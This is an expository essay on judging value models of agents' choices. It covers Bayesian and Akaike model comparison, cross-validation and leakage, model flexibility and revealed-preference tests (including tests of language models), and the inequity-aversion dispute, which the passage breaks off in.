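Under the last prior, an agent's choosing A more often than B is strong evidence for indifference. This result comes from the prior rather than the agent's behaviour. Most utility differences between −100 and 100 would make the agent choose the same option practically every time, and the free model is penalised for allowing them. A researcher who picks a wide range to seem open-minded is in effect assigning most of the probability to extreme behaviour. The choice of prior can favour the free model only slightly here, since no prior can give it odds better than 1.5 to 1, the ratio of the two models' best likelihoods.

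The marginal likelihood measures how well a prior anticipated the data, but a researcher who wants to predict more choices needs to know how good the model is after it has learned from the data. A very wide prior can lower the marginal likelihood and may do no harm to those later predictions. This is the main complaint of Lotfi and colleagues, who think it is a deeper problem than the usual criticism that the answer depends on the prior. They show that among neural networks the marginal likelihood can even be negatively correlated with accuracy on new data. As a partial remedy, they suggest scoring a model only on its later predictions, made after it has learned from some of the data.

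The Bayesian and Akaikean answers can therefore conflict even with a sensible prior. If an agent picks A 535 times in 1,000, the free model gains 2.45 in log-likelihood, more than the 1 that Akaike's criterion deducts for its extra parameter. Yet a Bayesian comparison with a uniform prior from 0 to 1 favours exact indifference by about 2.2 to 1. By Akaike's estimate, 0.535 is the better value for forecasting the agent's next thousand choices. Someone asking whether the agent has any preference between A and B may still reasonably be doubtful.

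### Cross-validation

Cross-validation, which Steele and Werndl illustrated with six data points, estimates predictive accuracy directly. With one choice of A left out of the 20, 11 of the remaining 19 are A, so the free model gives the missing choice a probability of 0.58. With one choice of B left out, 7 of the remaining 19 are B, so the probability is 0.37. The logarithms of these probabilities, added up over all 20 choices, come to −14.55, close to Akaike's −14.46.

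| Score (nearer zero is better) | Fixed at 0.5 | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood at the best value | −13.86 | −13.46 |
| After Akaike's deduction | −13.86 | −14.46 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | −13.86 | −14.55 |
| Log marginal likelihood, uniform prior from 0 to 1 | −13.86 | −14.79 |

With more data, researchers usually split the observations at random into ten groups and leave out one group at a time. The method needs no prior and no parameter count, and it accounts for the overfitting caused by any decision that the researcher repeats in each round. For instance, if a program chooses the form of the utility function, she can have it choose again in each round without the omitted group's data.

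Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) prove in *Cross-validation* that, for least squares, a cross-validation score is a better estimate of the average error of models fitted to different samples from the same population than of the error of the researcher's own model. If her sample was an unlucky one, the score won't reliably reveal it. They prove the same of a single split into fitting and test data.

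The standard margin of error for a cross-validation score can be too small. Every observation is used for both fitting and testing, so the errors in different groups are correlated, which the standard formula ignores. Bates and colleagues simulated a problem with 90 observations and 1,000 possible predictors, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time, and would have needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach the intended rate. Bates and colleagues propose a nested version of cross-validation that gives wider intervals. Without a correction like this, a small difference between two value models' cross-validation scores is weak evidence that one predicts better.

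### Repeated questions

Held-out data guard against overfitting only if they do not largely repeat the fitting data. Suppose a researcher asks an agent 100 questions ten times each, then sets aside 100 of the 1,000 answers at random. For nearly every answer she sets aside, most of the other nine answers to the same question remain in the fitting data. If the agent has an arbitrary favourite answer to each question and gives it 90 per cent of the time, a table of the most common answer to each question would match about 90 per cent of the held-out answers. But the table contains no utilities and would do no better than chance on a new question.

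Leakage occurs when questions used to fit a model also appear in its test set, which inflates the test score. Exact repeats are easy to find, but near-duplicates have the same effect, such as the same two divisions of money in the opposite order or with every amount a penny higher. To prevent this, the researcher should hold out all the answers to a question and to every variant of it. If the claim is about new people, the researcher should hold out all the answers from some people. A random split is a fair test only of the claim that the agent will answer these questions as it did before.

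Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) prove in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that all models that fit the same data exactly have the same error when new outcomes are collected in the same situations. Each model predicts the outcome already recorded for each situation, so their predictions there are identical, whether they contain a profound theory or a list of answers. Repeating old questions therefore can't distinguish between the models, and only new situations can. In the squared-error formula, an exact fit is the case *k* = *n*, where the error is zero on the data used and 2*s*² on new outcomes, half of it from the old noise and half from the new.

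Akaike's criterion is also misleading when an agent simply repeats its earlier answers, because it counts every choice as a separate piece of evidence. The effect is the same as copying the data. If someone recorded each of the 20 choices three times, 12 in 20 would become 36 in 60, and the free model's gain would rise from 0.40 to 1.21. That is more than the deduction, so the free model would now win, although nobody had learned anything new about the agent.

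### Trying many models

Each of these corrections applies to a model the researcher chose before comparing scores. They do not by themselves solve the problem Mayo raised, in which a researcher tries many models and reports only the one that scores best.

Searching through many models can mislead badly even when every individual comparison is correct. In a big sample, an irrelevant parameter raises the log-likelihood by more than 1, and so passes Akaike's test, about 16 per cent of the time. If a researcher tries 20 independent irrelevant parameters, at least one will pass 97 per cent of the time. The same problem arises with held-out data, because selecting a model by its score on those data is a form of fitting. If 20 models that do no better than coin flips make unrelated predictions about the same 100 held-out choices, the best will score about 59 per cent on average.

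The marginal likelihood can completely fail to penalise overfitting when someone searches for a theory after seeing the choices. A theory that the woman was bound to make exactly the six choices she made gives them a probability of 1 and has no free parameters to average over. Only a judgement that the theory was absurd to begin with can count against it.

The cleanest remedy is to test the chosen model once on further data that played no part in the search. Bates and colleagues also mention other statisticians' corrections for the error of a model chosen by cross-validation. Without either remedy, a reader needs to know how many models the researcher tried. Hitchcock and Sober's defence of accommodation depends on protection against overfitting, which an unreported search removes even though the AIC or held-out score still looks good.

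Some results are strong enough to survive any plausible search. If the choices were independent of one another, an irrelevant parameter would produce a gain as large as Charness and Rabin's 18.9 less than once in a billion tries. The claim that putting *some* weight on other people's payoffs improves the model is therefore well protected against overfitting. Claims about which of several similar utility functions is best are much less secure, because the gains are smaller and there are more alternatives.

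### Very large models

By the formulas above, a model with as many parameters as observations should be nearly useless for prediction. Neural networks often have far more parameters than observations, match their training data perfectly and still predict well, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes as benign overfitting. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues found that image-recognition networks had enough capacity to fit random labels perfectly, yet could classify new images when trained on real labels.

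Andrew Gordon Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a much simpler model does the same. He fits a curve containing powers of *x* up to the 150th, with a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fitted curve is practically straight, because the penalty for using the higher powers is too large. If the data are pure noise, the curve uses the higher powers and goes through every point. The model can represent almost any curve, but among those that fit the data, the penalty favours a simple one. In a smaller comparison, Wilson found that a 15th-power curve with such a penalty predicted at least as well as both an unpenalised one and a quadratic, for every amount of data he tried.

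He connects this to a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, the error on new data is at most the training error plus an extra term. This term shrinks with the number of observations and grows with the length of the shortest description of the fitted model. A network with millions of parameters can have a short description if its parameters follow a pattern that lets the file containing them compress well. A bound of this kind guaranteed, with 95 per cent confidence, that one such network would misclassify at most 16.6 per cent of new images in a standard test.

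Researchers disagree about why neural networks tend towards simple solutions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) reports a belief that the training algorithm causes this. Wilson doubts that the algorithm is essential. He cites an experiment in which researchers guessed parameter settings at random until one fitted the data, and the resulting networks predicted competitively. He suggests that in a large network the simple solutions vastly outnumber the bad ones, though he calls the full explanation an open question. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) also treats the question of when overfitting does harm as largely unsolved beyond least squares.

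A related puzzle is double descent. As a model gains parameters, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak around the point where it can fit the data exactly, and then falls again. Curth and colleagues re-examined the best-known examples outside neural networks and found that the earlier researchers had changed how they added parameters partway through. With decision trees, they first enlarged a single tree and then, when it could grow no further, averaged more and more trees. Averaging adds parameters but makes the predictions smoother. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against the number of parameters the models effectively used on new inputs, it followed the familiar pattern of a fall and then a rise. They did not test whether the same holds for neural networks.

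The simple correction still works, but *k* is not always the number of free parameters in the model, and Efron's formula already allows for this. If an agent chose A in 12 of 20 choices, a researcher who doubts that the preference is strong might add 20 imaginary choices of A and 20 of B. Her estimate becomes 32 in 60, or 0.53, and each real choice now moves it only a third as far as before. The model still has one free parameter, but by the formula it has a third of one in effect. Researchers do something similar when they pull each person's estimated weight towards the group average. When a value model is fitted by plain maximum likelihood to far more choices than it has parameters, nothing pulls the estimates in this way, and the ordinary deduction is about right.

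## Which behaviour a value model rules out

A model with only a few parameters is unlikely to overfit much when it is fitted to thousands of choices. It may still fit well simply because it would have fitted whatever the agent did. Cross-validation won't reveal this. When the questions repeat, even a table of an agent's usual answers can pass cross-validation, and a researcher could draw up such a table for any agent. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) note in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* that cross-validation tends to favour increasingly flexible models as data accumulate. To judge how much evidence a good fit provides, a reader therefore also has to ask which behaviour the model could not have matched.

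### Utility that can depend on anything

Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea. No ranking of the three drinks produces those choices. A researcher can still describe her as maximising utility by treating "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was juice" as two outcomes with different utilities. The researcher could also assign a utility of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything she could have done instead. This second method can describe any behaviour as maximising utility, even that of a stone rolling down a hill.

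Fudenberg and colleagues call utility maximisation vacuous when preferences may depend on the menu without restriction, because the theory can then explain any data. It rules out behaviour only through restrictions on what utility may depend on, what form the utility function takes and how much its parameters may change between choices.

Forbidding utility from depending on the rejected alternatives at all would be too strict. In Charness and Rabin's games, people were far less willing to make a sacrifice for someone who had just turned down an even split, and a model that ignores such facts will be wrong. But if a researcher adds "the alternative was coffee" to the list of outcomes only because the choices were cyclic, the addition is ad hoc in Popper's sense unless it has testable consequences elsewhere.

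### Two choices that refute a model

The one-weight function scores each option as (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other's payoff. Suppose an agent takes (6, 6) over (10, 0), and then (8, 2) over (5, 9), where each pair lists the agent's own payoff first. In the first choice the scores are 6 and 10 − 10*w*, so *w* must be above 0.4. In the second they are 8 − 6*w* and 5 + 4*w*, so *w* must be below 0.3. No weight satisfies both conditions, so these two choices are enough to refute the model if there is no choice noise.

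A researcher might respond that the agent dislikes inequality, and subtract a penalty *k* for every unit of difference between the payoffs:

$$u = (1 - w) \times \text{own} + w \times \text{other} - k\,|\text{own} - \text{other}|$$

The first choice now requires *w* + *k* > 0.4 and the second requires 10*w* + 2*k* < 3. Setting *w* = 0 and *k* = 0.5 satisfies both, with scores of 6 against 5 in the first choice and 5 against 3 in the second. Many other settings also satisfy both, all with *k* above 0.125.

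The repaired model fits, but it has not become empty. When the agent has more than the other person, the function reduces to the agent's own payoff minus (*w* + *k*) times the gap between the payoffs. Choosing an equal split therefore amounts to buying the removal of a gap, at a price:

| Equal split | Alternative | Cost to the agent | Gap removed | Cost per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | (10, 1) | 3 | 9 | 0.33 |
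| (6, 6) | (10, 0) | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| (5, 5) | (9, 3) | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |

The agent has already paid 0.40 per unit, so every setting of *w* and *k* that fits the first two choices implies that it will also pay 0.33 and take (7, 7) over (10, 1). This prediction is risky because no setting fits all three choices if the agent takes (10, 1). The model does not predict whether the agent will take (5, 5) or (9, 3), because nothing so far shows whether it would pay 0.67. With *w* at 0, the agent takes (9, 3) if *k* is 0.5 and (5, 5) if *k* is 1.

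### Counting the excluded patterns

An agent can answer these four questions in 16 different ways. The one-weight model produces five of them as *w* increases and rules out the other eleven. With the inequality penalty, the model can produce eight. The agent can answer the three questions in the table in only four ways, because an agent that gives up a larger amount must also give up any smaller one, and in each case it can choose either option in the question about (8, 2) and (5, 9). A model whose utility may depend on anything can produce all 16.

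The same kind of count works when the researcher knows nothing about what the options contain. Five items make ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of pairwise choice. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 strict rankings of the items, so about 12 per cent of the patterns fit some ranking. With three items, six of the eight patterns fit, so someone who answers at random will look perfectly consistent three times out of four. With ten items, only about one pattern in ten million fits. Consistency is therefore weak evidence of stable values if the agent compared three things and very strong evidence if it compared ten. If the researcher instead allows ties and lets the agent pick either of two tied items, a model that ranks all five items equally fits all 1,024 patterns.

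In *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success*, Selten proposed weighing such counts against a theory's successes. He subtracts the theory's area (the share of all possible outcomes it allows) from its hit rate (the share of cases it gets right). Suppose 100 people answer the four questions, and the one-weight model can match 60 of them while the model with the penalty can match 75 (both figures are invented).

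| Model | Hit rate | Area | Selten's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Weight and inequality penalty | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Utility may depend on anything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With the penalty, the model fits 15 more people but also allows three more patterns, and its score on this measure is lower overall. If everyone answered by tossing coins, each model would score about zero, because its hit rate would equal its area on average.

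### Testing for any utility function at all

Economists have a version of this test for purchases that does not need a formula for utility. If someone buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the second basket would have left her with money to spare, and more is always better, she must like the first strictly more. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out any chain of these comparisons that returns to its starting basket and includes a strict preference.

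In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if some well-behaved utility function accounts for all of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places his theorem in a line of work from Paul Samuelson's first axiom of 1938 to Hal Varian's testing procedures of 1982. The theorem also gives a finite list of linear inequalities, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes as the constructive check on whether the data satisfy the axiom.

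For example, someone has £10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost £1 and loaves £2, she buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices are swapped, she buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only £8, so a utility function in which more is better could explain her purchases only if it ranked each basket strictly above the other, which is impossible.

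Few people pass such a test over many purchases, so Afriat also devised an efficiency index, which measures how far a researcher must relax the test before the contradictions disappear. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that at a level of 0.95 the researcher counts a basket as worse than the chosen one only if it would have cost less than 95 per cent as much, as though the consumer threw away 5 per cent of her budget. The shopper above scores 0.8, because the rejected baskets cost 80 per cent of what she spent.

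The test still assumes that her tastes stay the same between purchases, that only the quantities matter to her, and that she prefers more to less. Without the last assumption, any purchases would be consistent with maximising utility, because she could be indifferent to everything.

The test may also be easy to pass. Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, measured how often a consumer who chose at random would fail. R Documentation's *Computes the Bronars power index for a given axiom* describes the usual procedure. A computer simulates a consumer who spends her whole budget but picks the quantities at random, and counts how often she violates the axiom. With the two budgets for apples and bread, she violates it only if each purchase falls on a particular third of its budget line. The power is therefore one in nine, or 11 per cent. A random shopper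 would pass 89 per cent of the time, so Selten's measure gives a shopper who passes a score of 1 − 0.89 = 0.11.

If the prices had been the same both times and only the budget had changed, no pair of purchases could have violated the axiom. A researcher who wants a demanding test has to choose enough budgets that cross. If she tolerates smaller violations and counts only an efficiency below 0.8 as a failure, the power in the example falls from 11 to 4 per cent.

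Completely random choice is a rather weak benchmark, since hardly anyone shops like that. Hjertstrand (2021), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, instead simulates consumers who allocate only a fraction of their spending at random, and applies the method to experiments on altruism. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the burden of proof in *Are consumers rational?*. Their null hypothesis is that the consumer behaves randomly, and they describe her as approximately maximising utility only if she does well enough to reject it.

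### Language models as shoppers

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) used Afriat's index to test versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama, with 100 simulations for each kind of decision. GPT and DeepSeek scored higher on rationality than Qwen and Llama. To check that the test had enough power to detect violations, the researchers also simulated 100 agents that divided each of 25 budgets at random. These agents failed a separate test of whether their answers could pass for a human's, so the task did at least distinguish human choices from random ones.

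A high score means that some stable utility function over the goods fits the model's answers. This is a real restriction, but very simple rules can meet it. A program that always spends half its budget on each of two goods would score a perfect 1, because an agent whose utility is the product of the two quantities would do the same. Comparing a language model with random agents therefore cannot show whether it weighed the options or applied a rule of thumb learned from economics textbooks.

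*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* adds that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the type of decision. The theorem is about one agent facing explicit budgets, so a researcher has to decide what counts as the agent and its budgets when she tests a language model. If rewording a prompt changes the answers, she can treat the two wordings as different situations, each with its own utilities, but this brings her closer to the utility function that fits any behaviour.

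### Near misses

Selten's area works well for theories that sort outcomes into allowed and forbidden, but it can mislead when outcomes vary continuously. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang illustrate this in the 2026 published version of their paper. Suppose an experiment yields two numbers between 0 and 1, so each possible result is a point in a square. One model allows every point where the second number is larger than the first. Another divides the square into a fine grid, like a chessboard, and allows alternate cells. Both have an area of half the square, but the chessboard model always allows a point close to the actual result, so it rules out almost nothing.

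Most value models have the opposite problem. In a common experiment, people state the sure amount of money they would accept instead of a lottery. If a researcher asks about 25 lotteries, each possible set of answers is a point in a 25-dimensional space, and a formula with three parameters traces out a surface with no volume in that space. As Einsiedler (2026) points out in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, Selten's area is then zero for every such formula, however much behaviour it can approximate.

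Fudenberg and colleagues therefore measure how closely a model can approximate data that they make up. They generate random sets of answers subject to some basic constraints, for instance that a lottery with better prizes must receive a higher value. They fit the model to each set as well as they can, and compare its average error with that of a simple baseline:

$$\text{restrictiveness} = \frac{\text{average error of the best-fitting model on random data}}{\text{average error of the baseline on the same data}}$$

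A score of 0 means that the model can fit anything that satisfies the constraints. A score of 1 means that it fits random data no better than the baseline does. Completeness, which is reported with this score, is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the model achieves on real data.

| Model | Free parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
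| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| Logit level-1 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Logit cognitive hierarchy | 2 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The first two models describe how people value lotteries and were tested on answers from 179 people. In prospect theory, people distort probabilities, and in disappointment aversion, they dislike getting a prize worth less to them than the lottery. The other three models predict how people play an unfamiliar game. In the logit level-1 model, players respond noisily to an opponent who moves at random, and in the cognitive hierarchy models, players reason to different depths.

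Prospect theory removes 95 per cent of the baseline's error on data from real people, but it is so flexible that it also removes 72 per cent on randomly generated data. Some of its success with real people therefore comes from that flexibility. The logit level-1 model removes only 73 per cent of the error on real data, but it can fit almost none of the random data, so its success is better evidence of a regularity in how people play games.

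Different questions can make the same model more or less restrictive. Those lotteries had two possible prizes each. Prospect theory's restrictiveness rose to 0.57 with three prizes and 0.83 with six. A researcher who worries that her model could fit anything may therefore only need to ask harder questions, rather than find a new model.

The measure can also show that a parameter is not worth adding. Adding disappointment aversion to a model with only a curved utility for money barely improved completeness but substantially lowered restrictiveness. A parameter for how sharply people distort probabilities greatly improved completeness and lowered restrictiveness only modestly.

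All of these figures describe formulas whose parameters are free. Ruth's model has its numbers written down in advance, so it rules out much more than the formula does. Einsiedler tries to measure how much more by treating the parameter values that earlier research makes plausible as part of the theory. On her scale, which differs from that of Fudenberg and colleagues, the prospect theory formula scores 0.14 alone and 0.96 with those values included.

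She then drew parameters at random from the plausible values and predicted people's answers without any fitting. On average, prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it reaches when fitted, while disappointment aversion kept 3 per cent. When she drew from the whole permitted range, both predicted worse than always guessing halfway between the two prizes. The 66 per cent may be slightly too high, because the earlier research included the experiment that supplied the test data, though as one of 166 papers. Most of the content of these theories is in their parameter values, which researchers usually leave open.

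### One parameter that fits everything

It would be convenient if the number of free parameters showed how flexible a model was. The physicist Enrico Fermi once dismissed a colleague's calculation by quoting John von Neumann, who said that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with a fifth. Jin and Yuan (2024), who retell the story in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, also cite a later result by Steven Piantadosi: one parameter is always enough. His function is

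$$f_\theta(x) = \sin^2\!\left(2^{\,r x} \arcsin\sqrt{\theta}\right)$$

where *x* numbers the data points and *r* is a constant that sets the precision. For any scatter of points, some value of θ makes the curve pass as close to all of them as anyone likes.

A real number such as θ can have as many digits as needed. Each step in *x* moves the function to a later block of θ's binary digits, which determines the height of the next point. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) uses a function of this kind to reproduce sounds and pictures, and explains that θ contains the data without any compression or learning.

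A cruder version works for the woman who divided money with a stranger. Her six choices were B, A, B, A, B, A. Writing 1 for B and 0 for A gives the binary number 0.101010, which is 0.65625 in decimal. In this model, she takes B on her *n*th choice if the *n*th binary digit of θ is 1, and A if it is 0. With θ = 0.65625 the model fits perfectly, so its log-likelihood is 0, and it scores −1 after Akaike's criterion deducts 1 for its single parameter. Tom's model scores −3.69 after the same deduction. But the digit model contains nothing about money or strangers, and it predicts A for every later choice only because the remaining digits of θ are zeros.

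Counting patterns shows that this model rules out none of the 64 ways of making six choices, because some θ matches each one. Models with no free parameters also differ in how restrictive they are. On Einsiedler's scale, the rule that people value a lottery at its average payout scores 0.48, and the rule that they value it halfway between its prizes scores 0.25. In Fudenberg and colleagues' games, a second parameter made almost no difference to restrictiveness.

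### How much a good fit should persuade

In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), the psychologists Roberts and Pashler argued that their field was making a mistake by believing theories because they fitted data closely. A reader shown only the fit does not know how many possible results the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule those results out, or how likely they were to begin with.

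The restrictiveness measure addresses the first of these gaps. The second concerns noise in the data. If an agent's answers to the same question vary from day to day, a single answer to each of four questions may by luck match a pattern the model allows. The match is then weak evidence for the model, even if the model allows few patterns.

The third gap is that a model may exclude only behaviour that few people expected anyway. The model with the inequality penalty excludes eight of the 16 patterns of answers. In all eight, the agent pays a higher price to remove an inequality but refuses to pay a lower one, which few people would have expected of any agent, whatever they thought about inequality. So when the agent goes on to take (7, 7) over (10, 1), the model passes a test it could have failed, but so would plenty of other theories. A choice on which the plausible theories make different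 predictions would be more informative.

In *Model flexibility analysis does not measure the persuasiveness of a fit*, Evans, Howard and colleagues (2017) objected to a related practice. The example suggests one reason to agree with their title, which is that a count of excluded patterns gives absurd patterns the same weight as likely ones. Selten's area and the restrictiveness measure share this weakness to some extent. Fudenberg and colleagues reduce it by discarding random data that break their basic constraints, but they weight the remaining data equally.

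Roberts and Pashler said they knew of no lasting theory whose initial support came only from good fits. Rodgers and Rowe offered six examples, including Kepler's theory. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answered that the three examples from psychology were flawed. They said the three from outside psychology, including Kepler's, showed good practice because anyone could see how the data might have contradicted the theory. Vanpaemel (2020), in *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, also requires that a theory could plausibly have failed the test.

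### What choice noise does to a refutation

Two choices refuted the one-weight model only because the agent was assumed to take the better option every time. Under the logit rule, every choice has a nonzero probability at every parameter setting, so no single choice can refute the model. With the precision λ fixed at 1, the best weight for those two choices is 0.35. Each choice then has a probability of 0.38, and the pair has a probability of 0.14, lower than the 0.25 from coin flips. If the researcher also fits λ, its best value is zero. The model is then not refuted, but it describes the agent as choosing at random, and its weight on the other person's money has no effect on its predictions.

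The frequency of an agent's choices can still count against the one-weight model with noise. The model implies that an agent cannot take (6, 6) over (10, 0) more than half the time and also take (8, 2) over (5, 9) more than half the time. Suppose the agent faces each question 20 times, answers independently each time, and picks (6, 6) and (8, 2) 15 times each. Even under the setting most favourable to the model, the chance of at least 30 such answers out of 40 is about 1 in 900. Most researchers would give up the model on this evidence, although the choices don't strictly contradict it.

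A noisy model can make sharper predictions than a noiseless one. Under the logit rule, the difference in utility between two options determines the log odds of choosing one over the other, and these log odds add. If an agent chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 73 per cent of the time, it must choose A over C 88 per cent of the time. A noiseless ranking implies only that it prefers A to C. The logit level-1 model, whose only free parameter is its precision, was still among the most restrictive models that Fudenberg and colleagues tested.

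This extra content comes entirely from the assumption about noise and disappears if the researcher relaxes that assumption. If she lets precision differ between pairs of options, the model can fit any choice frequencies whose majority choices follow a ranking. With five items, it then allows the same 120 of the 1,024 possible patterns of majority choices. If she also lets the utilities depend on the pair, the model can fit any frequencies and can't be tested.

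Estimating how often a person chooses each option requires asking the same question many times, and people remember their earlier answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a researcher with access to those probabilities can read off the choice probabilities directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) does this, and treats the axioms of random utility as restrictions to check, because the architecture doesn't guarantee them. One check is how much of the probability falls on the options offered. Another tests for position bias, since a model that is indifferent between two options and doesn't favour whichever comes first should give each label a probability of one half.

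## Carrying parameters over and re-estimating them: the inequity-aversion dispute

A researcher who wants more than a good fit can try her value model on new data. What she can learn from this depends on whether she carries the parameters over or re-estimates them first.

She may carry over the parameter values she set on the old data unchanged. If the predictions fail, the model's form, those values, or both are wrong for the new situation, but the failure does not show which. She may instead re-estimate the parameters on part of the new data and test the model on the rest. A failure then counts against the form alone, because the old values are not used. Or she may re-estimate the parameters on all the new data and report the fit. This can refute almost nothing, because the model fails only if the data contain a pattern that no parameter values could match.

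Suppose the woman whose *w* was 0.3 with a stranger now divides money with a colleague she dislikes, and usually keeps what she can. She chooses £10 for herself and £2 for him over £9 for herself and £8 for him. The carried-over model, with λ at 1, gave that choice a probability of only 0.25. If Tom re-estimates the weight on half of her new choices, he gets a value near zero, and the model predicts the other half well. The utility function has passed a test, but only with a very different value for the weight that was supposed to measure what she cares about.

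Between 2005 and 2010, economists argued about the difference between carrying parameters over and re-estimating them in the inequity-aversion model of fairness. The economists who proposed the model set its parameters using one game, applied them to four others, and later used different parameters.

### The model

In the ultimatum game, most proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent of the money, and responders often reject low offers. Yet in laboratory markets people readily accept extremely unequal outcomes. They also tend to stop contributing to a common fund, unless they can pay to punish those who contribute nothing, in which case most contribute a great deal. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed a single utility function for all of this:

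$$u = x - a\,\max(y - x,\,0) - b\,\max(x - y,\,0)$$

Here *x* is the person's payoff and *y* is the other person's. Each pound by which she is behind lowers her utility by *a*, and each pound by which she is ahead lowers it by *b*. At *b* = 0.5, someone who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a pound and giving it to the other person. With several other players, the model averages these reductions over all of them.

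Fehr and Schmidt assumed that *b* is at least 0, below 1 and no greater than *a*, so nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. They also assumed that *a* and *b* vary between people, and that some people have both at zero and care only about their own money.

### What an ultimatum game reveals

Let the sum be 1 and the offer be *s*. If the responder rejects it, both players get nothing and her utility is 0. If she accepts an offer below one half, she gets *s* and falls behind by 1 − 2*s*, so she accepts when

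$$s - a(1 - 2s) \ge 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad s \ge \frac{a}{1 + 2a}$$

Someone with *a* = 0.5 therefore rejects any offer below a quarter of the money, and someone with *a* = 1 rejects any offer below a third. The lowest acceptable offer never exceeds half, however large *a* is. A researcher can calculate a responder's *a* from her lowest acceptable offer.

The proposer's *b* is much harder to recover. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − *s* and is ahead by 1 − 2*s*, so his utility is

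$$(1 - s) - b(1 - 2s) = (1 - b) - (1 - 2b)\,s$$

When *b* is above one half, the proposer's utility increases with *s* up to an equal split, so he offers half whether his *b* is 0.51 or 0.99. When *b* is below one half, every extra penny he offers lowers his utility, so he offers only what he thinks will secure acceptance. His offer therefore shows whether his *b* is above or below one half, but a researcher can narrow it further only by assuming what the proposer believes about responders. Under Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions, proposers with *b* between 0.235 and 0.5 offer four-ninths, and those below 0.235 offer a third.

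### Why the exact value matters elsewhere

In a public-goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common fund. Every pound in the fund pays *m* pounds to each player, where *m* is less than 1 but large enough for the group to gain. A selfish player contributes nothing, because she gets back less than a pound for each pound she puts in.

If a player's companions have all contributed everything, holding back one pound gains her 1 − *m* but also puts her a pound ahead of everyone else, which lowers her utility by *b*. She therefore contributes only if *b* is at least 1 − *m*. When *m* is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, and an ultimatum offer shows which side of it her *b* falls on. When *m* is 0.4, the threshold rises to 0.6. Two proposers with *b* at 0.55 and 0.65 would both have offered an equal split, but here the first will hold back her money and the second will contribute.

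Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain an experiment by Fehr and Gächter, which used groups of four and set *m* at 0.4. After contributing, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Fehr and Schmidt showed that a few people can make everyone contribute if their *a* is high enough that they punish free riders at their own expense and their *b* is high enough that they contribute willingly.

### One distribution and four other games

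Fehr and Schmidt described the population with four types of people:

| Share of people | *a* | Lowest acceptable offer | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | Anything | 0 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 30% | 1 | 33% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4 | 44% | 0.6 |

Fehr and Schmidt chose the values of *a* to roughly match how often responders in ultimatum experiments reject offers. For *b*, they noted that about 40 per cent of proposers offer an equal split, 30 per cent offer between 40 and 50 per cent, and the rest offer less. The equal splitters could have had any *b* from 0.5 up to 1, and Fehr and Schmidt gave them 0.6.

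They then applied this distribution to four games with different participants, so they carried over a description of a population rather than any individual's values.

| Game | What the model implies | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Nine proposers compete for one responder | The responder gets everything | The responder got everything after five or six rounds |
| Five responders compete for one proposer's offer | The proposer keeps everything in at least 83% of groups | By the last round, 71% of responders would accept nothing and another 9% would accept 2% |
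| Public goods without punishment | Almost nobody contributes | 73% contributed nothing in the last round |
| Public goods with punishment | Full contribution is possible in 61% of groups | About 80% of players contributed everything |

The agreement is good for a model with such simple types, though not exact. In the game with competing responders, for instance, the average offer in the last round was still 15 per cent, and Fehr and Schmidt suspected that play had not yet stabilised.

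Selfish players would behave as the model predicts in every game in this table except the one with punishment. The first three successes show that a model with fair-minded people is compatible with apparently selfish behaviour, which was half of the original puzzle, but they give no reason to prefer it to a model in which everyone is selfish. Among the four new games, only the one with punishment could give such a reason, and it is also where the exact value of *b* matters most.

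### Was 0.6 chosen to fit?

Avner Shaked, an economist at Bonn, emailed several hundred colleagues a pamphlet titled *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005). In it he argued that the numbers in the distribution could not have come from the ultimatum data and that Fehr and Schmidt had used the other games to complete it. He later made the case with the game theorist Ken Binmore in *Experimental economics* (Binmore and Shaked, 2010), where they treated the research on inequity aversion as a case study in why their field needed stricter standards.

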